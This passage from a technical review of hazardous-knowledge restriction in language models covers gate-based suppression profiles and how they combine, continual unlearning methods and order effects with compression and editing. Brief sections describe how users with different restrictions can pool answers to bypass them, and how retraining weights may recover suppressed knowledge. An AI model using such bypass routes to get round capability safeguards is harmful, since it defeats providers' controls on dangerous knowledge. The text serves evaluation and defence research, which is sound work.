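The first three terms come from Rauba and colleagues, except for the floor at chance, and the fluency term is new. The penalty P is severe. A loss of 2 points in one group exceeds the tolerance by 0.01, which lowers the score by 100 × 0.01 = 1. Reducing biology accuracy to chance would raise the score by only about 0.87, because the model started 43.4 points above chance on the questions the search used. Accepting a measurable loss of accuracy would therefore almost never improve the score.

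The search rejected any profile with a perplexity ratio above 1.10, whatever its score, which eliminated most candidates. It chose among the rest by rescoring each one on 1,000 random resamples of the questions and comparing the lower quartiles, because the highest scorer on a particular set of questions might have been lucky.

No cybersecurity profile met the 1.10 limit on either model. On Qwen3, the researchers deployed the profile with the lowest ratio, 1.12. Among single-gate changes within the limit, the stronger ones reduced cybersecurity margins about 36% as much as the average for biology and chemistry, partly because the model answered fewer cybersecurity questions correctly to begin with. On matched sets of questions it already answered correctly, cybersecurity was about as easy to damage as biology but harder than chemistry.

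### Combining two profiles

When a user falls under two restrictions, the system takes the stricter setting at every gate. The result is the meet of the two profiles. The join is the opposite combination, which takes the looser setting at every gate and matters when users share their answers. With three gates and ten levels, where 10 is fully open, the two combinations might look like this:

| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 | Gate 3 |
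|---|---|---|---|
| Biology profile | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Chemistry profile | 6 | 10 | 3 |
| Meet (both restrictions) | 4 | 10 | 3 |
| Join (looser of the two) | 6 | 10 | 10 |

Because the settings are nested, the meet of two profiles at a gate is always one of their two settings. At gate 1, the biology profile keeps a subset of the components that the chemistry profile keeps, so their meet is the biology setting. If each restriction had kept an arbitrary selection of components, the overlap could be smaller than either selection, and the combined model would have a setting that neither profile specified.

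A provider can form the meet for any user with almost no computation and without a new search, but the resulting model may no longer be useful.

### What the profiles cost on held-out questions

The table gives the held-out results on Qwen3-1.7B from Vanagas and colleagues. Suppression is the drop in WMDP accuracy. The last three columns show collateral loss on adjacent subjects, collateral loss on distant subjects, and the perplexity ratio. Accuracy figures are in percentage points.

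| Profiles in force | Biology suppression | Chemistry suppression | Cyber suppression | Adjacent loss | Distant loss | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.09 |
| Chemistry | 3.9 | 5.3 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 1.10 |
| Cyber | 3.8 | 4.9 | −1.0 | 0.6 | −1.9 | 1.12 |
| Biology and chemistry | 6.8 | 6.9 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 6.0 | 1.18 |
| Biology and cyber | 5.0 | 9.4 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.22 |
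| Chemistry and cyber | 3.5 | 6.9 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.27 |
| All three | 6.1 | 9.0 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.37 |

On adjacent subjects, the separate losses of 1.7, 2.3 and 0.6 points sum to 4.6, and the combined loss was 4.1. The interaction is therefore −0.5 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The interactions for pairs look similar, ranging from −1.2 to −0.6 points on adjacent subjects and from 0.2 to 0.8 on distant ones. On distant subjects, adding the cybersecurity profile to the other two reduced the loss from 6.0 points to 3.7. From this table alone, a reader would conclude that adding the separate losses predicts the combined loss reasonably well.

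SmolLM2-1.7B, by contrast, had a large combined loss on distant subjects in the held-out questions and almost the same loss, 17.0 points, on the questions that the search had used. The loss therefore isn't an accident of how the questions were split.

Nobody has shown why the two models differ. SmolLM2 is the weaker model, starting about 26 points above chance on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 40 for Qwen3 on the held-out half. A weaker model may well have smaller margins, which would leave it more exposed to the threshold effect, but Vanagas and colleagues report margins only for Qwen3. Without SmolLM2's margins, there is no way to distinguish a threshold effect from true interaction in that model.

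SmolLM2's three profiles were also not entirely harmless. They didn't harm accuracy on distant subjects, but each had a perplexity ratio above 1.10, which exceeded the researchers' fluency limit. If those ratios multiply, the combined ratio was above 1.33. Qwen3 had a combined ratio of 1.37 and lost only 3.7 points on the same subjects, so a ratio in this range doesn't by itself imply a collapse in accuracy. The result also comes from one set of three profiles in one small model, so it shows that a large interaction can occur in a real model but is weak evidence of how often to expect one.

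The restrictions also did little to limit the capabilities they targeted. On the held-out half, Qwen3 started 40.1 points above chance in biology, and the biology profile lowered its accuracy by 3.8 points. The cybersecurity profile slightly raised cybersecurity accuracy while lowering accuracy in biology and chemistry. The biology profile lowered chemistry accuracy more than biology accuracy. The profiles seem to make the model worse at science in overlapping ways rather than restrict three separate domains. On SmolLM2, the chemistry profile raised chemistry accuracy by 4.1 points. Profiles strong enough to bring all three domains near chance would probably cause much larger utility losses than those in the table, both separately and together.

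### A second figure for Qwen3

In a table comparing the two models, Vanagas and colleagues also report a combined loss of 7.0 points on distant subjects for Qwen3, nearly twice the 3.7 points above. The two figures almost certainly describe different profiles. The table's Qwen3 suppression results come from an earlier set of searches, in which the biology profile lowered held-out biology accuracy by 8.0 points instead of 3.8. The researchers don't say whether the 7.0 comes from those searches too, but it can't come from the deployed profiles, because no combination of them lost more than 6.0 points on held-out distant subjects.

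Profiles that suppress more should lose more utility, so the two figures don't conflict. The comparison table doesn't give the separate losses behind the 7.0, so an interaction can't be calculated from it. The 3.7 is the figure to use for checking whether losses add up, because its separate losses are known to be 2.9, 2.9 and −1.9.

### Single questions under two profiles

Totals can hide changes in individual answers, so Vanagas and colleagues tracked the margins on single questions in adjacent subjects under the biology and chemistry profiles. On held-out questions, the combined effects had a slope of 0.66 against the sums of the separate effects. A slope of 1 would mean that the effects add, so the combined reductions were, if anything, smaller than the sums.

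The pair still lost the 3 questions out of 92 mentioned earlier, which are too few to estimate a rate. Yet its total loss was 2.9 points, below the sum of 4.0. The interaction can therefore be near zero even when the combination causes new losses, if these roughly cancel against double counting and against wrong answers that the combination turned into right ones.

### A shared budget for fluency

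Perplexity was far more predictable than accuracy. Multiplying the separate ratios came close to the measured ratio for every combination on Qwen3:

| Profiles in force | Product of separate ratios | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | 1.20 | 1.18 |
| Biology and cyber | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Chemistry and cyber | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| All three | 1.34 | 1.37 |

Perplexity has no threshold, so it rises even when a restriction makes the right token only slightly less likely. The product is still only a prediction, because restrictions that together disable a component and its backup could do more damage than it predicts.

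The combined ratio for biology and chemistry was below the product of their separate ratios, plausibly because the two profiles close two of the same gates. The meet applies the stricter setting at each shared gate, but the product includes the damage from both settings. The join of the two profiles contains only this shared part, and its ratio was 1.02. Dividing the product, 1.20, by 1.02 gives about 1.18, which matches the measurement.

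Suppose a provider wants the model to stay within a ratio of 1.10 however many restrictions a user carries. If n restrictions cost the same and their ratios multiply, each can have a ratio of at most

1.10^(1/n)

Splitting 1.10 equally gives two restrictions about 1.05 each, three 1.03, five 1.02 and ten 1.01. Vanagas and colleagues allowed a single profile the whole 1.10. A biology profile at 1.09 leaves a factor of only about 1.01 (1.10 / 1.09) for everything else. It would also be wise to reserve some of the 1.10, since the measured ratio for all three profiles was 2% above the product. With 2% reserved, three equal restrictions get about 1.025 each.

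Accuracy can fall even when the ratio is small, however. The join of the biology and chemistry profiles had a ratio of 1.02 but still lost 4.1 points of accuracy on held-out distant subjects. A fluency budget must therefore be paired with a separate test of accuracy under the full combination.

### Searching for the combination directly

When independently chosen profiles were combined, none of the 24 runs on Qwen3 or the 4 on SmolLM2 produced a meet with a ratio within the limit of 1.10. This is unsurprising because the ratios multiply, and if two profiles are each close to the limit, their product is about 1.21.

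Vanagas and colleagues report that a single joint search did find meets within the limit. A joint search chooses the profiles together, so it can reject a setting that does little harm alone but much more alongside the others, and it can favour gates that serve several targets at once. The overlap in the table above suggests that many such gates exist, at least for biology and chemistry. The researchers mention the joint search only in a note, without its accuracy results. It shows that the fluency limit is reachable, but not how much suppression the combination keeps or how much it reduces performance on the retain set.

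With separate profiles, a provider searches once for each hazard and can then form any combination without another search. If every combination needs its own joint search, three hazards require 7 searches and ten require 1,023. Only the combinations that real users have would matter, and there may be few of them. A provider could also search for each profile separately under a limit of 1.03, and would then not need to search for combinations. Vanagas and colleagues didn't try this, and the limit might be too tight to allow any suppression.

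### Whether the suppression survives

Vanagas and colleagues prove that closing more gates cannot restore suppressed knowledge if an assumption they call monotone elicitation holds in the target domain. The same assumption gave the floor under the combined loss. Under it, a profile that has brought biology performance close to chance keeps it there whatever other profiles are added.

Single gates often violate the assumption. Among the 383 exceptions in 2,016 measurements mentioned earlier, the largest gain was 4.3 points. Similarly, *The Truth is in There* (2023) reports that, for many matrices where cutting the rank helps at all, the model improves steadily as the rank falls before it gets worse. In GPT-J, an older language model, the best layers to cut depended on the task. Closing a gate to suppress chemistry could therefore improve the model's performance in biology.

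The proof needs much less than the full assumption, though. It compares a meet only with the profiles that make it up, and it tolerates exceptions. If combining profiles never raises target accuracy by more than some slack s above the lower of the separate accuracies, then:

accuracy under the meet ≤ chance + ε + s

where ε is how far above chance the original profile left the model. On Qwen3's held-out questions, no combination gave back more than 2.4 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant.

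On average, combining profiles strengthened the suppression. The researchers combined 13 profiles into 54 pairs and 24 triples, and compared each combination with each of its members on that member's target domain. Suppression was weaker with the combination than with the single profile in 35 of the 180 comparisons. The average additional drop was 2.8 points for both biology and chemistry and 1.8 for cybersecurity. Results for SmolLM2 were less consistent, with weaker suppression in 17 of 36 comparisons. Only one SmolLM2 effect remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The three profiles together lowered biology accuracy by 6.9 points more than the biology profile alone did.

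In these results, adding restrictions didn't noticeably undo earlier ones, but there was little suppression to undo. Qwen3's held-out biology accuracy began at about 65% and was still about 59% with all three profiles in force. The theorem is most useful for a profile that reduces accuracy to chance, and no profile in the table comes close. Linear detectors trained on the model's internal activity suggested that the knowledge the profiles did suppress was mostly gone rather than hidden. That finding applies only when users can do no more than send queries. Someone who can retrain the weights may recover what a gate suppresses, as Rauba and colleagues acknowledge.

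### Users who share their answers

Two users with different restrictions can get around both by working together. If one is barred from biology and the other from chemistry, each can ask the model the other's blocked questions and pass on the replies. Gates can't prevent this, because each reply goes to a user who is entitled to it. This is the simplest case of the theorem by Vanagas and colleagues on pooled answers.

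A greater worry is that both users could be barred from the same domain and still get around the restriction. Suppose the provider suppresses biology for one user by closing gate 1 and for the other by closing gate 3. Each model may keep some knowledge that the other lost, so the two users can compare replies and use the better one. The join of their profiles has both gates open and is the unrestricted model. In the Qwen3 experiment, the biology and chemistry profiles shared two gates, but the cybersecurity profile shared none with either. Three of the four possible joins were therefore identical to the unrestricted model.

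Exchanging text between two restricted models isn't quite the same as running the join. The two models may be unable to solve a problem that needs both missing parts inside one network, and the theorem doesn't imply that they can. The join is still the sensible configuration for a provider to test, because it is the strictest single configuration that includes everything each user's model can compute.

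Giving all users who share a restriction the same profile for it protects that restriction when they collaborate. Suppose one user has the meet of the biology and chemistry profiles, and another has the meet of the biology and cybersecurity profiles. Both meets are at least as strict as the biology profile at every gate, and so is their join. The biology restriction therefore still applies to the users' combined work, to the extent that monotone elicitation holds.

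Joint search can break this protection. If the provider searches separately for each combination, the first user's biology restriction may be in different gates from the second user's, and pooling can then undo it. The provider could avoid this by fixing the biology settings first and searching only over the other gates, but that gives up some of the freedom that let the joint search meet the fluency limit.

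## Successive unlearning requests

Rank gates leave the stored weights unchanged, so a provider can combine profiles in any order and open the gates again later. Unlearning rewrites the weights, so when a second request arrives, the developer has to start from weights that the first one has already changed and damaged.

Continual unlearning means removing knowledge from one model through a series of requests over time. Most research on it concerns privacy and copyright, where requests to delete data arrive at unpredictable times. The language models in the experiments below have about 1 to 14 billion parameters, and most have 8 billion or fewer.

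### How unlearning changes the weights

Ordinary training makes the training text more probable. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, does the reverse on the forget data, which is the text the model should no longer know. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning methods, define the quantity to minimise as:

forget loss = average of log p(y | x)

Here p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to answer y after prompt x. The logarithm falls without limit as p approaches zero, so unless the developer stops it, gradient ascent keeps changing the weights long after the model has lost the answer. It also doesn't distinguish sensitive words from ordinary ones such as "Who is the author of", which the model needs for many other questions.

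Developers usually add a retain loss, as Li and colleagues did, to preserve the model's performance on the text in the retain set. This loss is either the ordinary training loss on that text or a measure of how far the model's predictions on it have moved from the original model's.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a gentler form of gradient ascent. It multiplies each gradient by a factor that shrinks as the forget text becomes less probable. If r is the text's current probability divided by its probability under a reference model, the factor is 2r^β / (1 + r^β), where β is a setting. With β = 1, the factor is 1 at the start and 0.18 when the probability falls to a tenth of its original value. If the developer resets the reference to the current model before each request, the factor starts at 1 again.

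### Cascading degradation

Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, give two reasons why a series of unlearning requests does so much damage. The first is accumulative decline, in which each request reduces the model's utility and the losses add up. The second is cascading degradation, in which earlier requests partly erase the data that a later request targets. The developer then unlearns that data at full strength, which is more than it needs, so the model loses more utility than necessary.

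Wuerkaixi and colleagues use a yes/no classifier as their theoretical example. Gradient ascent pushes on each item with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability of the right answer. An item at p = 0.9 gets a push of 0.1. If an earlier request has lowered p to 0.5, the push is 0.5, five times as strong, and the same number of training steps moves the weights further. For two requests with correlated data, they prove that unlearning the second set causes a larger change when it follows the first than when it starts from the original weights. The proof doesn't extend to language models.

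They tested the idea on TOFU, a set of questions about fictional authors that a model first learns through fine-tuning. The model unlearned five groups of authors in turn, using NPO with a retain term. Before it began unlearning each later group, its probabilities for the correct answers had already dropped substantially.

They then compared continual unlearning with independent unlearning, in which each group is removed from a fresh copy of the original model. They adjusted the learning rates so that both procedures produced about the same amount of forgetting. Each continual request still reduced utility more than its independent counterpart, and the losses grew over the sequence. They also compared continual unlearning with joint unlearning, which removes all the groups requested so far together. At matched forgetting, utility fell much more steeply under continual unlearning than under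 joint unlearning, where the drop was mild.

The main results on Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, show how much utility it loses over successive unlearning requests. Utility here is a score between 0 and 1 that combines several tests of retained knowledge.

| Requests completed | Utility | Lost in this request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.524 | – |
| 1 | 0.482 | 0.041 |
| 2 | 0.447 | 0.035 |
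| 3 | 0.381 | 0.066 |
| 4 | 0.309 | 0.073 |
| 5 | 0.184 | 0.125 |

The fifth request cost three times as much as the first, even though the researchers halved the learning rate after each one.

Comparing successive with independent unlearning tests for interaction, using the separate losses as the baseline. The comparison is good evidence that the starting point matters, but it doesn't isolate cascading degradation, because a model whose margins have already shrunk would lose more answers after the next change even if the next group's data were fully intact. The same threshold effect occurs with gates.

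An experiment by Wuerkaixi and colleagues supports the cascading explanation more directly. They alternated between requests to unlearn news articles and requests to unlearn Harry Potter books. Removing a book after a set of news articles did less damage than removing it after another book. When the sequence returned to news, the standard methods again caused a large loss of utility.

### How fast the losses compound

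Suppose each request removes 3% of the remaining utility. After 20 requests, the model keeps 0.97^20 = 0.54, or 54% of its original utility, whereas adding the losses would predict that it keeps 40%. To keep 90% after 20 requests, each request can remove at most 0.5%, and over 300 requests the limit is 0.035%. A 0.035% loss is a handful of questions on all of MMLU, so a test of a single request can't show that the method is safe for a long series.

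A constant rate also predicts real sequences poorly. Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026) ran five TOFU requests on Llama-3.2-1B, each to unlearn two authors, in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*. In the table below, the predicted share of utility remaining after five requests is the share remaining after the first, raised to the fifth power. The first row uses the Phi-1.5 results above, and the others use the Llama-3.2-1B results.

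| Method | Kept after one request | Predicted after five | Measured after five |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO with retain term (Phi-1.5) | 92% | 66% | 35% |
| Gradient ascent | 87% | 51% | 27% |
| NPO | 97% | 88% | 83% |
| SimNPO, a variant with no reference model | 90% | 58% | 77% |
| Training the model to refuse | 94% | 73% | 6% |

In four of the five rows, the first request makes the method look safer than it is. Refusal training is the worst case, with a 6% loss on the first request followed by near-total collapse. SimNPO is the exception, since its largest single loss came with the first request.

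Part of the acceleration comes from the scoring. The utility score is a harmonic mean, which is dominated by its lowest component. If three components score 0.6, 0.6 and 0.01, their harmonic mean is 0.03, although two of the three abilities are intact. A score near zero therefore means that the model has failed on at least one component, but not necessarily on all of them.

### Hundreds of requests

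Five requests are few for a service that deletes data on demand. In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) applied gradient ascent to Llama-3-8B. A single removal had little effect, but accuracy on both the forget data and the retain data fell sharply within 25 successive requests. Unlearning is meant to lower accuracy on the forget data, but when accuracy on the retain data falls with it, the method is breaking the model rather than removing specific information.

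Their longer tests went up to 300 requests. Each request was small because the forget and retain data all came from the same 600 short synthetic items. After 300 requests of plain gradient ascent, Llama-3-8B scored 24.4% on MMLU, which is about chance, compared with 66.0% for a reference model that had never seen the forget data. The same method reduced measured retain utility to zero by 180 requests on Qwen3-14B and by 60 on Llama-3-8B, but the two models differ in more than size.

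Adding ordinary training on the retain set changed the pattern. On Xu and colleagues' retain measure, where 1 would match the reference model, Llama-3-8B scored almost zero after 60 requests but recovered to 0.48 after 300. A retain term can evidently repair some of the damage, so utility doesn't always fall with each request.

### Weight drift

Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, studied how successive unlearning requests change a model's weights. They removed 12 artistic styles or 12 kinds of object from Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, and used a classifier to check which styles and objects it could still produce. They used both sequential removal, which started each request from the latest weights, and simultaneous removal, which went back to the original weights each time and removed every concept requested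 so far.

The sequential and simultaneous models both worked well for one concept. As the sequence grew, the sequential model lost the ability to draw unrelated things, and after 12 removals it no longer produced meaningful images. The simultaneous model kept much more of its ability.

To explain the difference, Lee and colleagues measured weight drift, the distance between the current weights and the original ones. Drift grew rapidly under sequential removal but stayed nearly constant under simultaneous removal, even as the number of concepts increased. Sequential removal had used more training steps, which could have caused the greater drift, so the researchers ran a version in which both procedures stopped as soon as they had removed the concepts. After six concepts, each procedure had taken 2,100 steps, but the sequential model had drifted much further.

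They also give an approximate limit on how much drift can hurt. If d is the drift, g the size of the retain loss's gradient at the original weights, and h the size of its curvature there, then:

change in retain loss ≤ g × d + ½ × h × d²

A well-trained model is near a minimum of its loss, where the gradient g is close to zero, so the squared term dominates as drift grows. The formula ignores higher-order effects, which could matter after many successive unlearning requests.

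The squared term also shows when removals interact. Suppose the curvature is the same in every direction and two requests move the weights by d_A and d_B. The squared distance is then

|d_A + d_B|² = |d_A|² + |d_B|² + 2 d_A · d_B

The last part is the interaction, which is zero if the two changes are perpendicular. Twelve perpendicular changes of length 1 cause 12 units of loss, the sum of their separate losses. If all twelve point in the same direction, the drift is 12 and the loss is 144 units.

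In practice, the weight updates from different unlearning requests can overlap heavily. The main removal method in the study replaces each unwanted concept with a harmless one, and when different concepts had the same replacement, their weight changes were highly correlated.

However, the distance a model drifts doesn't alone determine which abilities suffer. When Lee and colleagues removed the style "Abstractionism", the styles whose names were closest to it in the model's text representation lost the most accuracy. The experiments used image models, so they support the drift explanation for language models only by analogy.

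### Redoing all removals at once

The most direct remedy is to return to the original weights after every request and remove everything again. This avoids most of the accumulated loss, but the compute required grows quickly. In Lee and colleagues' matched test, removing one to six concepts simultaneously took 300, 400, 800, 700, 1,300 and 2,100 steps. A developer who redid the removal at each request would need the sum, 5,600 steps, while sequential removal needed 2,100. If each redo takes as much compute as unlearning its requests one by one, n requests take n(n + 1)/2 times the compute of a single request. For 300 requests, that is 45,150 times instead of 300. Batching requests would reduce the compute but delay the deletions.

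The developer must also keep all the forget data, which for privacy requests includes the texts people asked to have deleted. Wuerkaixi and colleagues consider joint unlearning unrealistic in practice.

An alternative that takes less compute is to unlearn each concept separately from the original weights and then merge the resulting models. Among the general-purpose methods Lee and colleagues tried for limiting drift, merging preserved the most ability overall. But merging averages the weight changes, which can leave some of them too small to remove their concepts. When the researchers moved gradually from the original weights to the unlearned ones, a concept stayed intact until a critical point and then vanished abruptly.

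### ALKN: changing fewer weights

Wuerkaixi and colleagues designed ALKN, short for Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation, to counter both accumulative decline and cascading degradation. It starts by training a copy of the model to know the forget data better. It then moves the original weights in the opposite direction:

new weights = old weights − 0.8 × (strengthened weights − old weights)

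If a weight is 2.0 in the model and 2.5 in the strengthened copy, its new value is 1.6. Strengthening is ordinary training, so its loss has a lower bound and it is less likely to diverge than gradient ascent.

Three additions adapt this to a series of requests:

- Each token's training loss has a weight that depends on how well the model still knows it. The weight is 0.5 for a token with probability 1 and about 0.007 for one with probability 0.5, so half-forgotten data gets much gentler treatment.
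- A mask narrows the set of weights that may change, from all of them at the start of a request to 30% at the end. It favours weights whose change suits both forgetting and retention, and avoids those that earlier requests altered.
- Any weights that earlier requests altered also get a lower learning rate.

After five unlearning requests on TOFU, ALKN left Phi-1.5 with a utility of 0.453, while NPO with a retain term left it at 0.184. Without ALKN's token weighting, utility ended at 0.335 and the model forgot more than necessary, as expected from cascading degradation.

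Wuerkaixi and colleagues claim that ALKN keeps over 95% of a model's utility, but several of their results are lower. Phi-1.5 kept 87%. After unlearning three Harry Potter books, Llama-2-7B kept 73% of its score on a test of general text completion. Standard NPO with a retain term scored zero on that test.

### FIT: treating requests differently

Before changing any weights, Xu and colleagues' method, FIT, splits the text of each request into chunks and compares them with earlier requests. FIT drops a chunk that closely resembles earlier material, unless leaving it out would noticeably change the model's loss on the request. That exception matters for texts such as "My name is Alice" and "My name is Bob", which look alike but contain different private facts.

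FIT then estimates how strongly the model depends on the remaining text, using the size of the loss gradient at the model's input. When the dependence is low, it uses an aggressive method (training on random labels). It uses NPO when the dependence is moderate, and NPO with a retain term when it is high. Finally, it switches off each layer in turn, measures how much the loss on the request changes, and updates only the 25% of layers with the largest change.

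After 300 unlearning requests, Llama-3-8B scored 65.6% on MMLU, a collateral loss of 0.4 points. Choosing the method for each request mattered most. Without that step, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 14.1% instead of 57.0%.

Qwen3-14B also lost less than a point on MMLU, but its GSM8K accuracy fell from 84.8% to 74.3%. A developer who measured only MMLU would have missed this 10.5-point drop. Multi-step arithmetic may be more fragile than recall because one wrong step makes the final answer wrong.

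### Orthogonal projection

Belieni and colleagues' method blocks changes that would affect what earlier requests removed. Let L_i be the forget loss of an earlier request i, g_i its gradient at the current weights, and Δθ the change that a new request makes. For small changes, L_i shifts by approximately the inner product of g_i and Δθ. The new request therefore leaves the earlier one undisturbed, to first order, if

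⟨g_i, Δθ⟩ = 0

A shift in the probability of the removed text would be harmful in either direction. An increase may mean the knowledge is returning, while a decrease means the model is unlearning the same thing twice and may lose utility for no benefit.

Computing g_i would require the earlier forget data, which the developer may no longer have. But the condition can be met without it. Consider one layer with weight matrix W. For a single input x, the gradient is δxᵀ, where δ records how the loss responds to the layer's output. If the new request changes W by ΔW, the layer's contribution to the shift is δᵀ(ΔW x), averaged over the earlier inputs. This is zero whenever ΔW x = 0 for each of them. It is therefore enough to store the main directions of those inputs as the columns of a matrix V, and to remove these directions from every new gradient G:

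projected gradient = G (I − V Vᵀ)

For example, if all earlier inputs point along (1, 0) and the new gradient is (3, 2), the projection leaves (0, 2). The next update then doesn't change the layer's output for earlier inputs, but can still change it for an input such as (0, 1). If the stored directions fully cover an earlier example at every layer and the developer projects every actual weight change, the model's output on that example does not change, however large the updates are.

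This condition does not protect the retain set directly, so the benefit to utility must come from not repeating earlier removals. That makes the method a useful test of cascading degradation. On Llama-3.2-1B, the method raised utility after five TOFU requests from 0.159 to 0.461 with gradient ascent, and from 0.496 to 0.532 with NPO. The original model scored 0.599.

The large gain for gradient ascent came with weaker forgetting. On a measure of how much the model still reproduced the removed answers, it scored 0.63 with projection and 0.30 without. NPO is better evidence, because with projection it kept more utility and also forgot slightly more. But the researchers tuned each version separately. On Llama-3.2-3B, the two versions of NPO already differed after the first request, when there was nothing to project away, so projection can't explain the whole difference. The researchers also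 ran each experiment only once, and their optimizer made some changes after the projection, so the protection was approximate.

The method can also run out of directions, because each request permanently reserves some. Belieni and colleagues allowed up to 256 per request in each layer. A layer with 2,048 inputs has 2,048 directions, so eight requests could use them all, and no later request could change that layer. Reserving fewer directions per request would allow more requests but protect earlier removals less completely.

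### Conflicting results

The table gives utility before and after the requests. Only figures on the same test and model are comparable.

| Test and model | Method | Requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, Phi-1.5 (Wuerkaixi and colleagues) | NPO with retain term | 5 | 0.524 | 0.184 |
| | ALKN | 5 | 0.524 | 0.453 |
| TOFU, Llama-3.2-1B (Belieni and colleagues) | NPO | 5 | 0.599 | 0.496 |
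| | NPO with projection | 5 | 0.599 | 0.532 |
| | ALKN | 5 | 0.599 | 0.004 |
| MMLU, Llama-3-8B (Xu and colleagues) | Gradient ascent | 300 | 66.0% | 24.4% |
| | ALKN | 300 | 66.0% | 62.2% |
| | FIT | 300 | 66.0% | 65.6% |

ALKN is the best method in one set of results and collapses in another, on the same benchmark. Belieni and colleagues argue that changing separate weights can't stop requests from interfering with each other, because every input passes through the whole network. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why ALKN still worked after 300 requests in Xu and colleagues' experiment. The studies used different models, request sizes and settings, and ALKN has many settings to choose. Both later studies also used ALKN as a baseline for the researchers' own method. Its performance probably depends heavily on the setup.

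Results for O³ also conflict. O³ freezes the base model and puts the removals in an added module, which a detector activates for relevant prompts. Xu and colleagues found moderate forgetting and utility on Llama-3-8B. On TOFU, Belieni and colleagues found that it kept nearly all utility but forgot little. When the targets were real people the model knew from its original training, O³ forgot well but kept almost no utility. FIT and orthogonal projection haven't yet had the same independent scrutiny, and neither study tests the other's method.

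### Many similar deletions or a few hazard domains

A developer who restricts hazardous knowledge may make only three unlearning requests, for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. None of these experiments removed those three subjects in turn, so their loss figures don't apply directly to that case.

Deletion requests often target text of much the same form, such as two users' blog posts or two author biographies, and gradient ascent suppresses the ordinary words they share each time. Xu and colleagues identify this repetition as one of the main causes of collapse. Distinct domains should overlap less, as the mixed sequence of news and novels suggests. Biology and chemistry aren't fully distinct, though, since in Vanagas and colleagues' gate experiments a profile chosen for one also lowered accuracy in the other.

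Each hazard request is also much larger than a typical deletion. It covers a whole field that the model learned in its original training, while TOFU covers facts that the model had only recently learned through fine-tuning. Belieni and colleagues' test with real people is closer to the hazard case, and projection helped less consistently there. After five requests, NPO had almost the same utility with projection (0.605) as without it (0.603), although it forgot more with projection.

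When there are only a few known hazards, it is usually better to remove them all together. The developer can legitimately keep the hazardous texts, and redoing three removals is practical. Li and colleagues did something similar when they alternated between biology and cybersecurity in a single unlearning run. If a fourth hazard appears later, the developer can return to the original weights and remove all four. Sequential methods are more useful when requests come too often to redo every removal, or when the earlier data is gone. Modules that the developer can switch off would avoid repeated changes to the shared weights, but they have to be built in from the start.

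Long sequences of unlearning requests can also cause a loss that ordinary retain tests miss. Ren and colleagues describe experiments in which an unlearned model could answer a harmless question on its own, but failed when the same prompt also contained a question about forgotten material. As a model unlearns more subjects, more prompts will contain one of them. Evaluators should therefore include prompts that mix retained and forgotten subjects, and repeat the test as requests accumulate.

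## Order effects between unlearning, editing and compression

After a developer uses unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, they usually change its weights again. They may compress the model because it is too expensive to run, or edit it because some of its facts have gone out of date. Neither change is meant to restrict a capability, but most restricted models are compressed, and compression can add to the utility loss or weaken the restriction. The outcome can depend on the order of the changes.

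Compression usually means quantization or pruning. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, by rounding it to one of a small number of values. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero. Knowledge editing changes the model's answers to particular questions, such as who holds an office, ideally without changing its other answers.

### Why the order matters

If each method always added the same fixed amounts to the weights, the order would make no difference. But a method calculates its change from the weights it starts with. Let ΔA(W) be the change that method A makes to weights W, and ΔB(W) the change that B makes. The final weights are then:

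A then B: W + ΔA(W) + ΔB(W + ΔA(W))

B then A: W + ΔB(W) + ΔA(W + ΔB(W))

These are equal if neither method's change depends on whether the other came first, which is rarely true in practice.

In a toy model, the answer is the sum of two weights, 3 and 1. An edit has to raise the answer from 4 to 5, and it spreads the increase evenly over the available weights. Pruning removes the smaller weight. If editing comes first, the weights become 3.5 and 1.5, and pruning then leaves only the 3.5, so the answer is 3.5 and the edit has failed. If pruning comes first, only the 3 remains, and the edit raises it to 5, which is the correct answer.

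For methods that train the weights, calculus gives the approximate size of the gap. Suppose A and B each take one small gradient step of size η. If g_A and g_B are the gradients of their losses and H_A and H_B the matrices of second derivatives, then:

(weights after A then B) − (weights after B then A) ≈ η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

Halving the size of both steps cuts the difference between the two orders to a quarter, so training with smaller steps should depend less on order. This isn't guaranteed for rounding and pruning, because a tiny change can move a weight across the boundary between two rounded values. Rank gates avoid this problem.

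### Measuring how well two interventions combine

Kolbeinsson and colleagues call any such change an intervention. In their framework, an intervention consists of an operation on the model, the settings for that operation, a loss that defines the intended update, and a success criterion scored from 0 to 1. They apply two interventions in both orders and calculate two measures for each criterion:

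order-free error = 1 − the better of the two scores

order sensitivity = the absolute difference between the two scores

The paper's printed formula for order-free error takes the smaller of the two scores, but its explanation and reported figures use the better one. When there are several settings, such as different levels of pruning, the measures become areas above or between two curves.

For example, one experiment used MEMIT to edit facts in Llama-3 8B and Wanda to prune a quarter of its weights. Edit success, which measures how closely the model's output matches the new answer, was 70.1% when editing came first and 94.6% when pruning came first. The order-free error is 1 − 0.946 = 0.054, and the order sensitivity is 0.946 − 0.701 = 0.245.

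On WMDP, a lower score means better unlearning, so the reported order-free error is the lower of the two accuracies. Its best meaningful value is the chance level of 0.25 rather than 0.

Neither measure isolates the interaction between the methods. Order-free error includes whatever a method fails to achieve alone, so a high value needn't come from the combination. For example, MEMIT and Wanda had an order-free error of 0.97 on a strict test of whether editing leaves unrelated answers unchanged, but the unmodified model scored only 0.04 on that test, an error of 0.96.

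### The experiments

Kolbeinsson and colleagues tested 417 combinations of ten methods, mostly on Llama-3 8B:

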